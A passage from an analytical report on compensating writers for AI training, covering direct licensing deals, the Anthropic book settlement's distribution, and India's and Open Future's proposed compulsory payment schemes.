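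The Office also thought that an available licence weakens a fair use defence, in line with the trial judge's reasoning in the Ross case. The Copyright Alliance, a lobby group, keeps a running list of AI licences to illustrate what it calls "robust and expanding licensing markets" (*AI Licensing*, 2025). A list of licences on offer is much weaker evidence of a functioning market than a list of sales would be.

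IFRRO, the international federation of societies for text and images, published a study with the law professor Eleonora Rosati in October 2026. It combines legal analysis with a survey of nearly 2,000 people. *IFRRO Releases New Study on AI, Copyright Issues* (Albanese, 2026) reports that more than 90 percent of respondents agreed generative AI had directly reduced rightsholders' earnings, and 96 percent thought copyright law didn't protect them adequately. More than half believed AI licences would "greatly improve their economic situation".

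IFRRO's members would sell those licences and deduct their costs from the proceeds, so they have a direct interest in the answer. The survey also measures what people believe about earnings rather than actual earnings. The belief about licences is probably too optimistic, because ALCS already collects from thousands of licensed organisations, and in September 2026 about 60 percent of the writers it paid received £100 or less.

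### Direct deals and the publishers they leave out

Large publishers have done better by selling directly to AI companies. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025 the *Journal* reported that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. A year's payment under either deal would equal a large share of what PLS distributes annually to all the publishers it pays.

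A direct deal can also be good for writers if they have a say in it. HarperCollins's deal offered $5,000 per book for a three-year licence, with half going to the author. That $2,500 is about twice what the average writer paid by ALCS in March 2025 would receive over three years at the same rate. Authors could refuse, and many did so publicly. Newspapers, however, usually own their staff's work, so they don't have to ask staff for permission or pay them separately.

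Rob Kelly, who tracks AI licensing deals, had logged 99 by September 2026. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports his finding that training is becoming less common in the deals. This suggests that publishers increasingly sell access for AI answers, which ILC covers, and that demand is shrinking for one of the uses the CLA's store serves.

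Some deals follow lawsuits. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Brazil's *Folha* settled its case against OpenAI with a commercial agreement. Other deals stay private for a time. Davies reports that Condé Nast's multi-year deal with Meta became public when the publisher's former chief executive mentioned it.

AI companies also differ in how many publishers they buy from. In the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of*, Madhav Chinnappa, a former director of news partnerships at Google, observed that OpenAI seemed to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. Google signed a few more, while Amazon and Microsoft were trying marketplaces. Google has since expanded its own scheme, which pays publishers according to the value Google attributes to their content (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value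 AI licensing program to publishers*). That could reach smaller publishers without a collecting society, but it leaves the buyer to measure what it owes. Leeds seems to have had such schemes in mind when he said at ILC's launch that the internet didn't need "another black-box payment experiment".

Collecting societies present their licences as a complement to direct deals. Serena Dederding of the CLA told a UK Parliament committee that direct deals tended to involve large publishers and that many other rightsholders couldn't yet reach the market. But direct deals reduce what an AI company would pay for everything else.

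Suppose the text of all publishers would be worth $100 million a year to an AI company, and the five largest supply $80 million of that value. Once the company has bought their archives, the thousands of remaining publishers can add at most $20 million a year. If they can block the company's crawlers, they could ask for up to that amount for a collective licence. If the company can crawl their sites for free, it will compare the price of the licence with the expected cost of legal claims. If those claims average $3 million a year, it has little reason to pay more than that.

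Under American law, an AI company can expect especially small claims from small publishers. A court can award up to $150,000 per wilfully infringed work, but normally only if the owner registered the work before the infringement or soon after publication. A magazine with two editors probably hasn't registered every article, and proving its actual losses could cost more than it would win. The company may therefore rationally choose not to pay the magazine, while settling with a newspaper that has lawyers and registrations.

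Blocking crawlers would raise the price more reliably, but it is getting harder. Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating* reports that 12.9 percent of AI bots bypassed voluntary restrictions, up from 3.3 percent six months earlier. The institute campaigns against concentrated corporate power, but the deals fit its description of a market in which a few large publishers have contracts, the number of marketplaces is growing, and the majority get nothing.

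ILC's flexible terms add to the problem. Boyden said at the webinar that publishers can join one month and leave the next, and that they should negotiate directly if they can get a better price. This makes it easy to recruit members, but buyers can't be sure the most valuable ones will still be there in a year. ILC also can't credibly threaten that all its members will refuse to license their work, because an AI company can offer the largest ones separate deals.

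Small publishers may do better with small buyers. West told Digiday that start-ups were building specialised models for fields from finance to horticulture and that he wanted to assemble collections of text for them. A start-up making an assistant for plant nurseries would gain little from a national newspaper's archive, and it may not have the staff to negotiate with 40 gardening magazines. It could license all 40 through a collecting society, much as a small business buys a photocopying licence.

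## The Anthropic book settlement

To license books for AI, a collecting society would have to list the books, find their owners and divide each payment between author and publisher. The administrators of a $1.5 billion court settlement have been doing this for nearly half a million titles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, is paying authors and publishers whose books it downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement shows how hard it is to pay large numbers of book authors, but it can't show what AI companies would pay voluntarily, because a lawsuit forced Anthropic to pay and it received no licence in return.

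### What Anthropic paid for

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction authors Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic had downloaded books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis in 2021 and Pirate Library Mirror in 2022. Judge Alsup ruled that training was fair use but the piracy was not, so the three could still seek damages for the downloads. In July 2025 he let them sue on behalf of everyone who owned rights in eligible books from the two collections. Anthropic settled in August, about three months before the trial was due to start.

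The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) bars authors and publishers from suing over Anthropic's past piracy and copying of the listed books. They can still sue over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards, and over anything its models write. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and it told the court that it had not trained any commercially released model on them. Some objectors wanted the settlement to include a licensing scheme, but Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, ruled that this went beyond its scope.

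The settlement's price of about $3,000 per title reflects the damages a jury might have awarded. American courts can usually award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and more if the infringement was wilful. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* reports Alsup's remark at the preliminary approval hearing that Anthropic could have bought printed copies to scan for as little as $1 each. The price is therefore a poor guide to what a developer would pay for a book's text.

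### Which books made the list

Up to seven million works seemed eligible at first, according to Publishers Weekly (2025), but the final list has 482,460. The larger figure probably includes many duplicates. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or an ASIN, Amazon's identifying number. It also had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

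Leaving out unregistered books strengthened the legal case and made the owners easier to find. Owners who register too late normally have to prove their losses, and registration within five years creates a presumption that the details on the certificate, including the owner's name, are correct.

It also meant that some authors lost money because of a publisher's oversight. One author complained on social media that her first publisher had failed to register three of her books but would still get half the payment for the two it did register. At $1,500 per share, she had lost $4,500 and the publisher was due $3,000. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* reports that Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for such mistakes. The Guild, which represents American writers, wants other publishers to do the same.

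Several Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, also objected to the rules for the list. Martínez-Olguín replied that owners of books outside the list had given up nothing and could still sue. The right to sue is usually worth little to owners of unregistered books.

### Finding the owners

JND, the settlement's administrator, collected addresses from more than 170 publishers, writers' organisations, the Copyright Office and commercial book databases. It sent notices to 594,945 potential claimants. Excluding undeliverable notices, it reached at least one potential owner for 99.5 percent of the listed titles.

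By April 2026, claimants had come forward for 440,490 titles, or 91.3 percent of the list. The Authors Guild puts the usual rate in class actions at around 10 percent. This is strong evidence that the owners of large numbers of books can be identified. But the list contained only books with a registration and an identifying number, which are the easiest to trace. A society that wanted to license every book an AI company might use would also have to find the owners of unregistered, foreign and long-forgotten ones.

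The claim rate also counts titles rather than people. A title counts as claimed if only its publisher files, even if its author has never heard of the settlement. Publishers couldn't file on their authors' behalf, as Penguin Random House told its authors, but claimants had to name any other owners. An author named this way can still receive a share, though a comment on Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes the rule that owners forfeit their share if the administrator can't reach them or they don't respond.

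The size of the payment was probably a major reason people came forward. JND estimated its costs at about $15 million, or $31 per listed title, which is about 1 percent of a $3,000 payment. In the earlier example of a licence covering all of Llama 3's training text, a novel earned $9, so spending $31 to find its owner would have cost more than three times the royalty. A permanent society could reuse its records and spend less in later years. But it couldn't take over all the records from this settlement, because the publishing contracts that claimants submit in disputes remain under seal.

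### From the gross sum to the author

Every claimed title receives the same amount, regardless of sales. No money goes back to Anthropic, so the shares of unclaimed titles are split among the claimed ones. If owners had claimed all 482,460 titles, each would have received about $2,855. With 440,490 claimed, each receives $3,127, according to a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan that Writer Beware reproduces. The final payment may be slightly higher because the fund earns interest.

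The authors' lawyers first asked for $300 million and later lowered the request to $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded them $101.6 million, which is 6.8 percent of the fund and 3.75 times what they would have earned at their normal hourly rates. With expenses, a reserve for administration and $15,000 for each of the three lead claimants, deductions total 8.2 percent of the fund. PRS for Music deducts almost the same share, although it has had more than a century to build its systems.

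For novels, general nonfiction and university press books, the default is an equal split between author and publisher. The parties made this split optional because nobody could have reviewed every contract, as Bloomberg Government's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025) explains. An author whose rights have reverted, or who self-published, keeps the full payment. Co-authors normally divide the author's half equally.

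The settlement sets no default split for books from educational publishers. Each claimant states in good faith what share the contract gives them, but many of these contracts don't mention money from lawsuits. Sage, an academic publisher, told its authors that their share should match their royalty rate, which was 10 percent for one author. The Textbook & Academic Authors Association (TAA) called the email misleading, and Sage agreed to send a new one, according to Publishers Weekly.

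The table follows a novel with the default split and an academic book whose author accepts 10 percent:

| Step | Novel | Academic book |
|---|---|---|
| Gross sum per claimed title | $3,405 | $3,405 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$231 | −$231 |
| Expenses, administration and awards to lead claimants | −$47 | −$47 |
| Left for the title | $3,127 | $3,127 |
| Author's share | $1,564 (50 percent) | $313 (10 percent) |
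| Author's part of the first instalment | $1,102 | $220 |

The academic author would therefore lose $1,251 by accepting the publisher's reading of the contract. If she claims 50 percent and the publisher claims 90, the two have to negotiate. If they can't agree, a court-appointed special master decides, and neither side can appeal. The Textbook & Academic Authors Association (2026) warns that if only one claimant joins the talks, that claimant will probably get whatever it asked for. An author who ignores an email from the administrator could lose most of her share this way.

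Pressure from authors has changed some of these splits. Macmillan raised authors' share to 50 percent for its educational books, according to the Textbook & Academic Authors Association's *Good News Update*. The problem affects many authors. The association's *Bartz v. Anthropic Copyright Case* estimates that textbook and academic authors account for almost half the listed works, although those with university presses do get the equal split. Fixing the author's share in advance, as German law does, would avoid most of these disputes.

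### Appeals and the first payments

Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval on 25 September 2025, and Martínez-Olguín gave it final approval on 20 July 2026. In August, law firms that had worked on the case filed two appeals seeking part of the fees, as Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports. On 31 August, after the deadline, a class member also tried to appeal over the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the lawyers' fees.

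None of this delayed the payments for long. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) reports that in September both sides told the court the settlement had taken effect, provided no late appeal went forward. They expected the first payments by 15 November. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website later listed the week of 23 November instead, for titles whose claimants agreed on how to split the money.

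The first instalment is $2,203.56 per title, about 70 percent of the total. Anthropic could pay into the fund in stages until September 2027, but if it sold shares to the public, it had to finish paying within 30 days. The Authors Guild says Anthropic sold shares to the public in mid-November 2026, so the rest of the money should reach the fund in December.

Bloomsbury, a British publisher with 14,087 titles on the settlement list, received £7.2 million ($9.3 million) in its first payment, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement*. If it got half of each title's instalment, the payment would cover about 8,400 titles, or 60 percent of those it has on the list. The rest may be in dispute or unclaimed, or their rights may have returned to the authors. The estimate is rough because Bloomsbury also publishes many academic books, for which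 its share may not be half, but it suggests that dividing the money takes longer than finding the owners.

### How authors reacted

Graeber, one of the three who sued, said he was due around $3,100 for each of two books. In WNYC's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, he welcomed the money as confirmation that piracy is a crime but had mixed feelings about the outcome. Other authors wrote to the court supporting the settlement.

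Much of the anger in July 2026 was about publishers. When Bloomsbury announced how many of its titles were on the list, Writer Beware estimated the publisher's share of the settlement at $21 million, and authors responded bitterly. One commenter objected that a publisher that had already recovered every advance was taking half. Another replied that an equal split was far more generous than a normal royalty, and that a relative with several scholarly books on the list was happy to be paid and to have Claude use them.

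Twenty objectors told the court that the payments were too small. Some, worried about what Anthropic would do next, also asked the judge to make it credit sources in Claude's answers, delete its models or stop training on scanned books. She rejected all of these requests, so the settlement pays authors for Anthropic's past conduct but gives no new protection to those who believe that AI will take their readers. Authors can still sue over future training. The Authors Guild points out that Alsup's fair use ruling binds only the three lead claimants.

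Owners of 1,802 titles, fewer than 1 in 250, opted out in time. Those who stayed in may still have been dissatisfied with the settlement. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement FAQ* explains that an author could object to it and still claim the money, whereas opting out meant giving up a fairly certain payment to pursue an expensive lawsuit.

### Whether the price will spread

The Anthropic case was the first of dozens of AI copyright suits to settle, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). The Authors Guild predicted that the cost would push AI companies towards licensing. Any company that built its own library from pirate sites faces a real threat, because $3,000 a book for several hundred thousand books is a lot of money even for a large developer. But the settlement sets no legal precedent, and Anthropic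 denied wrongdoing.

Under Alsup's reasoning, a company that hasn't pirated anything can avoid the same bill more cheaply by buying a copy of each book, scanning it and training on the scan. The author then gets an ordinary royalty on one sale, or nothing if the copy is second-hand. In the earlier formula for a licence's value, the settlement greatly raises the expected cost of piracy but hardly changes that of training on purchased books.

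HarperCollins's licensing deal dates from 2024, so the settlement can't have influenced its price. The deal paid the author $2,500, about $900 more than the settlement pays, but it covered only selected books. The settlement pays for every claimed title on a much longer list.

Authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement may provide the next test of its price. By July 2026 about 100 of them, including the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, had filed their own lawsuits. Law firms had written to authors promising much larger awards, according to the Authors Guild's *Opting out of the Anthropic Settlement*. If a lawyer takes 40 percent of any award and the author has an even chance of winning, the award would have to exceed about $10,400 per title to beat the settlement's $3,127 on average, before expenses. That is well below the legal maximum of $150,000, but nearly 14 times the $750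 that courts most commonly award.

### What the money can do for new writing

If authors receive half of the money on average, they will share about $690 million, more than ten times what ALCS pays British writers in a year. WNYC puts the number of writers involved at more than 300,000, so the average would be at most $2,300 each. An author with one novel on the list would get about $1,560, equal to 52 hours' work at $30 an hour. An author with ten would get about $15,600, which could pay for several months of writing.

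The settlement can therefore fund some new books, but it gives nobody a reason to expect similar payments for books written now. Anthropic made its last download in 2022, so nothing published since then can qualify. The payments also go to authors' estates and retired writers. For someone starting a book now, the most useful lesson is to check that the publisher registers the copyright. As for the publishers' half, Bloomsbury says its priorities for capital are investing in its own business, paying dividends and making small acquisitions.

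Researchers could use the registration rule to measure whether the money led to more writing. Some authors missed out only because a publisher forgot to register their books, and they may otherwise resemble authors who got paid. Comparing how much the two groups publish over the next five years would be more reliable than asking recipients what they did with the money. The effect of $1,564 would be hard to detect, so the comparison would work best for authors with many titles.

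## Compulsory payment schemes proposed in India and the European Union

A legislature could make AI companies pay writers every year, without waiting for a lawsuit like the one against Anthropic. An Indian government committee drafted a plan for this in December 2025, and a European think tank published one for the European Union in November 2026. Under either plan, many copyright owners could no longer refuse to let AI companies train on their work, but they would receive a share of the companies' revenue.

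### India's mandatory licence

In April 2025, India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) formed a committee that recommends a statutory licence in DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025). The licence would let AI developers train on every copyrighted work they can lawfully access in return for royalties, and owners could not opt out. Developers would still have to buy access to paywalled works and could not break technical locks, but they would need no further permission. A newspaper with a paywall would therefore get the price of a subscription from each developer, plus its share of the royalties.

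A developer would pay no royalty while building a system. Once the system earned money, the developer would owe a fixed percentage of the system's gross global revenue every year. The committee chose a flat percentage because nobody can reliably measure how much a given work contributes to a model. A panel of officials and outside experts, with one member for rightsholders and one for developers, would set the rate and review it every three years. The courts could also review it. A developer that trained partly on its own material would pay proportionally less. At a rate of 2 percent, for example, a company that owned a quarter of its training data would owe 1.5 percent.

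The money would go to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT). Its members would be collecting societies, one for each class of work, such as music or literature. Developers would tell CRCAT what kinds of data they had used and where it came from, and CRCAT would use this information to divide the money among the classes. The society for literary works would then pay copyright owners who had registered their works with it, whether or not they were members. If a company fine-tuned a model only on news, the royalties for that model would go only to owners of registered news works.

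In September 2025 India's four registered copyright societies covered recordings, films, songs and scripts, but not books or newspapers. Another body, the Indian Reprographic Rights Organisation, might qualify to represent books and newspapers. If no society formed for a class of works, CRCAT would hold that class's money for three years and then move it to a welfare fund, which could pay for training, equipment or shared studios.

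Each society would choose its own distribution rule. If a society paid the same amount for every registered work, a poet who registered 200 poems separately might receive 200 times as much as a novelist with one book. Someone could also register thousands of machine-written texts. The committee expects societies to catch fakes with tools such as watermarks and content fingerprinting, but admits they may struggle at first.

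A society could instead grade works by their success. In the committee's illustration, a work's score depends on web traffic, licensing, citations, awards and social media. The top group of works receives 60 percent of the money, the middle group 30 percent and the bottom group 10 percent. This would mostly reward writers who were already doing well. If the groups held 100, 900 and 9,000 works, each work in the top group would earn 540 times as much as each work in the bottom group.

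A work could earn royalties from a system only if it existed when the developer trained that system. A new novel could not earn royalties until the next model was trained, which might be soon, but older books would keep earning alongside the novel. The committee's proposal does not reserve any royalties for recent work.

Companies would also owe royalties on systems they had already trained, partly so that new competitors would not be the only ones paying. However, the rule about lawful access would apply only to future training, and the committee would leave past piracy to the courts. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation, part of an Indian law school, warns in its *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* that a retroactive licence could oblige those courts to find no infringement. Piracy led Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion, so Indian authors might be giving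 up their most valuable claim in exchange for a royalty of unknown size.

### Why the committee rejected the alternatives

Most of the technology companies the committee consulted wanted a free exception for training, while the rightsholders all wanted voluntary licensing. The committee rejected both proposals.

It argued that a free exception would leave writers competing with models built from their own work, with no right to payment. It also predicted that people would produce less in the long run, so AI developers would have to keep reusing the same data. The first claim describes the problem fairly, but there is still little evidence for the prediction in books and reporting.

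The committee thought that an exception with an opt-out, as in Europe, would mainly help large companies. Small creators may not know that they can opt out, and they can't check whether a developer has respected their opt-out unless it discloses exactly what it used. The committee didn't want to require that much disclosure because it would burden developers and could expose their trade secrets. It also worried that if many creators opted out, models would be trained on narrow, biased data.

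The committee argued against voluntary licensing on the grounds that the internet may hold works by a billion owners, far too many to negotiate with, and that any of them could refuse. It also argued that, because established companies had already copied much of the web, a new permission requirement would mostly hold back start-ups. It thought an extended collective licence would solve part of the problem, but that a collecting society could demand too high a price and that some kinds of work have no such society.

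The committee found fault even with ordinary statutory licensing, because in Indian broadcasting the rates take years to set and users have to find and pay the owners themselves. CRCAT would spare AI developers that search by requiring writers to register. This creates a problem that the committee had recognised in opt-outs. Writers who don't know about the opt-out may not hear of the register either, and would again receive nothing.

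### Dissent, delay and a court ruling

Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, had members on the committee and dissented. It wanted an exception that covered commercial training, with a machine-readable opt-out for freely accessible pages and contract terms for everything else. The electronics and IT ministry supported the committee's plan but asked that companies below a minimum revenue owe nothing. Most members saw no need for a minimum, since a company with little revenue would owe little.

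The Indian government extended the comment deadline to 6 February 2026, according to CADE's *India extends consultation deadline on generative AI and copyright policy*. In December 2025, Deccan Chronicle's *DPIIT Panel To Release Second Working Paper on AI, Copyrights* reported that a second paper, on copyright in AI output, would follow in about two months. That paper was still unfinished in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

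In July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI's request for an interim order against OpenAI. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call this the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright. The judge found provisionally that OpenAI's training counted as fair dealing, an exception to copyright for purposes such as private use and research. According to Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, Bansal also thought that needing licences from multiple sources would make language models "economically unviable" to develop.

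The committee's plan avoids that concern about cost because it requires only one licence. The finding on fair dealing is a more serious problem for the plan, though it is preliminary and rests on the facts of ANI's case. The plan offers companies legal certainty in return for royalties, and they have less reason to want that bargain if training is already legal. Before the ruling, the Cyril Shroff Centre argued that the law can't force a company to take a licence for something that isn't infringement. Parliament could still require payment where fair dealing applies, but the royalty would then look much more like a tax.

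### The European debate

A study for the European Parliament recommended a similar scheme in July 2025, as DPIIT notes. EU law would permit training and give rightsholders a right to payment through collecting societies. On 10 March 2026 the Parliament passed a resolution on copyright and generative AI that called AI companies' widespread breaches of copyright "a clear violation of creators' fundamental rights", in a passage quoted by Rijo. The resolution also rejected a global licence that would let companies train in return for a flat-rate payment. It isn't binding, but the Parliament would have to approve any new EU copyright law, so its opposition to a flat-rate licence could be a serious obstacle.

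In 2026, the French AI developer Mistral called for a European content levy. Companies rarely ask for a charge on their own industry, but Mistral could gain from one. A levy might remove its uncertainty about opt-outs, and its larger American competitors would also have to pay if the law covered everyone who sells AI in Europe.

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, is consulting on copyright reform. It wants to improve creators' pay while giving AI developers easier access to protected works. Open Future, the think tank behind the European plan, points out in *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) that these aims conflict. Stricter opt-outs make data harder to get, and broader exceptions leave rightsholders unpaid. Voluntary licensing doesn't resolve the conflict, because the deals are mostly between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders.

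### Open Future's European fund

Under Open Future's plan, a company would owe money when it sold access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content, regardless of where the company was based or where it had trained the model. Researchers would pay nothing, and neither would developers who released a model under an open-source licence. Another company that charged European customers to use that model would have to pay.

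The charge would be a percentage of the company's EU revenue from supplying access to models. This is easy to calculate for a chatbot subscription, but Open Future does not specify how to count models that companies build into their own search engines or office software.

All the money would go into one EU fund. In return, copyright owners could no longer opt out of training on publicly available content. The fund would send the larger part through collecting societies to creators and other rightsholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. No one could waive the right to payment, so a publisher couldn't require an author to give it up in a contract.

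A second, fixed share would go to institutions that look after publicly available content, such as libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. This seems a sensible way to support projects like Wikipedia, whose volunteers don't write for money. Wikipedia could spend its share on servers and editing tools without pricing each contribution. The share would do less for people who need to earn a living from writing. Open Future hasn't said how large either share should be.

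The scheme would exclude anything behind a paywall or another access control, and the owner could still choose whether to license it. It would also exclude retrieval, so a newspaper could keep selling its current reporting to AI companies for use in their answers, whatever the fund paid for training.

The fund excludes paywalled text. A novel that readers can get only by buying it is presumably not publicly available content, so its author would get nothing from the fund. She could license it separately, but few novelists have received such an offer. The fund would mainly pay for text that anyone can read online for free, such as blogs, free news sites and public broadcasters' articles.

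### Who pays, who may refuse and who receives

| | Indian committee | Open Future |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Developers that earn money from AI systems, including ones they have already trained | Companies that sell access in the EU to models trained on publicly available content |
| What the charge applies to | Gross global revenue from the system | EU revenue from access to the model |
| Who may refuse | Nobody, though a developer must buy access to paywalled works | Owners who put their work behind a paywall or other access control |
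| Who receives | Copyright owners who register their works | Rightsholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers, and institutions such as libraries and open knowledge projects |
| Exemptions | None for small companies | Research and open-source releases |
| Retrieval | Outside the licence, which covers only training | Outside the scheme |

The amount a company owes depends heavily on whether the charge applies to global or local revenue. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year from AI worldwide, including $3 billion in the EU, and the rate is 1 percent. It would owe $200 million under the Indian formula and $30 million under the European one. There is some logic to the Indian approach, since a model trained on Indian novels earns money everywhere. But if 20 countries adopted it at the same rate, the company would owe 20 percent of its global revenue, whereas charges on local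 revenue alone could never total more than 1 percent.

The European plan is also harder to avoid. The Cyril Shroff Centre points out that India's Copyright Act applies only within India, so a company could train its models abroad and still sell them to Indians. Companies might also move existing training out of the country. The committee recognised that its scheme would be harder to enforce against a company that trained elsewhere. Indian legislators could fix this by basing the duty to pay on sales in India, as Open Future proposes for Europe.

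The two plans also differ on whom AI companies should support. *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025), by the think tank Open Future, calls the Indian plan probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government, but objects that it pays only rightsholders. The Indian plan is better for sustaining books, though, because it covers works that a developer has to buy. A novelist who registered could therefore be paid for a novel that was never free online.

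### Losing the right to refuse

Some writers don't want AI companies to use their work at any price. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (Aggarwal, 2026) cites a Spanish draft decree that failed after a severe backlash, even though it was milder than the Indian plan. The decree would have created an extended collective licence with an opt-out and a three-year limit on payments. An informal survey in Spain found that many authors would rather not license their works for AI at all.

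The Indian committee replies that the right to refuse is worth little to most people, who can't tell when a company has ignored their refusal. This is a good argument about small websites, but a weaker one about large publishers, which can use the threat of refusal to get a better price. It also doesn't address writers who object on principle. Some photographers stopped uploading pictures when a website used their work for AI training, and these writers might likewise publish less if they were forced to accept a royalty.

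Owners could respond to either plan by putting more work behind paywalls, and ordinary readers would lose access to it. The Cyril Shroff Centre predicts this for India. The incentive would probably be stronger in Europe, because a paywall there would let owners keep their full right to refuse, while in India it would only make the developer buy a subscription. But Open Future's fund would pay for text that stayed open, which might persuade some owners not to use paywalls.

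Aggarwal also asks how the Indian plan would treat robots.txt files, which site owners use to tell crawlers to stay away. The plan forbids developers to bypass technical protection, but it doesn't settle whether that includes a file that crawlers can ignore. The plan would also charge AI companies for work that writers have released under Creative Commons licences that let anyone use it commercially for free.

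### The three-step test

A compulsory licence would also have to pass every part of the Berne Convention's three-step test. World Trade Organization (WTO) members have accepted a similar test, so one government can bring a case against another at the WTO. The first step, which limits exceptions to certain special cases, can be strict. In 2000 a WTO panel ruled against an American law that let about 70 percent of the country's bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying, partly because it covered so many of them.

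Payment helps mainly with the third step, the ban on unreasonable harm to owners. The diplomats who revised the convention in 1967 used photocopying as an example. They thought a country could let businesses make a fairly large number of copies if it required fair payment. A very large number would conflict with normal exploitation and so fail the second step, and the country couldn't permit that even with payment.

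The Indian licence has one clear purpose, but it covers every class of work and every developer, so it may fail the first step. The second step depends on whether owners ordinarily sell licences for AI training. Hardly anyone sells them for forum posts, but HarperCollins has sold them for books, and each new deal like that makes it harder to defend a law that removes the owner's choice. India's registration rule might be challenged separately because the convention doesn't let countries make copyright depend on formalities, although the committee could reply that a collecting society has to know whom to pay.

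Open Future's plan is more likely to pass the second step because it leaves paywalled works to the market. But this narrower coverage would leave AI companies without permission for most books, the dilemma Wolters Kluwer's analysis described. A tax that funded writing would avoid the test if it left copyright unchanged. AI companies would then have little reason to support it, because they would pay the tax and still have to respect opt-outs.

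### Small payments and higher costs

The Cyril Shroff Centre expects the Indian scheme to create several new organisations, cost a lot to run and pay each creator too little to make a difference, because millions of people would share the money. The committee replies that difficulties with distribution don't justify abolishing the right to be paid, and that societies would improve over a few years. This is a reasonable defence of the right to payment, but it doesn't show that anyone would receive enough to keep writing.

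Registration would raise each payment somewhat, because fewer people would share the money. But small payments discourage people from registering. Owners claimed more than 90% of the titles in the Anthropic settlement, where about $3,000 was at stake for each title, and far fewer might fill in a form for $10. The amount per writer depends mostly on the rate, which neither plan specifies.

A low rate would cost users little. If a company passed the whole of a 2 percent charge on to them, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by about 41 cents. The committee cites Peukert's analysis, which recommends the lowest royalty that would maintain the supply of new work.

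The Indian charge could still hurt small developers, because it applies to revenue even when they make no profit. A start-up with annual revenue of $10 million and costs of $12 million loses $2 million a year, and a 2 percent royalty would add $200,000, or 10 percent, to that loss. The committee is right that such a royalty is easier to manage than a large fee before training starts. But a minimum revenue threshold would protect these companies at little cost to writers, since the largest developers earn most of the money.

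Open Future's plan would help small developers by exempting open-source releases. Open Future consulted Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, while preparing the plan, but says the proposal is its own. European developers would benefit from the end of opt-outs, so their interest in the plan doesn't show that writers would benefit too.

### Whether the money would reach authors

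Amsterdam law professor Elena Izyumenko thinks defenders of these payments often confuse authors with copyright owners. In an October 2026 paper, which Rijo describes, she examines the European Parliament's claim that AI companies are violating creators' fundamental rights. Because publishers, record labels and film studios often own the copyright, a law could raise a lot of money in creators' name but leave them with little or none of it.

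Her argument relies on the difference between property and an author's human rights. A 1966 United Nations covenant gives everyone a right to benefit from protection of the "moral and material interests" in works they create. The UN committee that oversees the covenant concluded in 2005 that this right belongs to human authors and does not protect companies' intellectual property. If the Parliament wants to rely on creators' human rights, it needs to ask how much of the money from a payment scheme would reach the writers themselves.

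As with photocopying income, nothing would require publishers to spend the money on new books, though they can reply that they would spend some of it that way. Izyumenko also examines two alternatives and finds weaknesses in both. A general AI levy for culture could fund new work, for instance, but it might give nothing to the people whose writing the companies used. A separate right to payment for each creator would reach those people, but the payments could be too small to help them.

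Her objection is especially strong against the Indian plan. The committee says that performers and authors whose works are used in films and recordings should receive royalties, but it guarantees no share for people who write books or articles. A publisher that owns the copyright in a novel could register it and collect the money. Open Future addresses the problem more directly, with a guaranteed share and a claim that nobody can waive.

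Even with a guaranteed share, authors might not gain the full amount. If a publisher expected a new book to bring its author €300 from the fund, it could lower the advance it offered by €300. Competition for popular authors would limit this, but a first-time novelist with one offer would have little power to resist. Authors of books under contract would be safer, because their publishers have already agreed to the advance.

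## What economic models predict about pay and output

No country has yet run a compulsory AI licence for text, so economists have tried to predict its effects with models, in which they assume how writers, AI companies and users behave and work out what follows. Peukert's model for the European Parliament supports a compulsory licence. Dai and colleagues argue that a collecting society could correct the low prices AI companies pay, especially for original work. But Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) show in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* how a creator could lose all her customers as a result of being paid.

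### Peukert's case for a compulsory licence

In Peukert's model, AI is more useful when developers can train on more of the existing stock of works and when new works keep that stock up to date. In plain notation, with his default values,

A = N × s^2.88 × f^0.5

where A is the most any user would pay for AI, N is the stock of works, s is the share of it that developers may use, and f is its freshness. Freshness is

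f = n / (0.015 × N), up to a maximum of 1

where n is the number of new works each month. The 0.015 means that the stock loses 1.5 percent of its usefulness every month.

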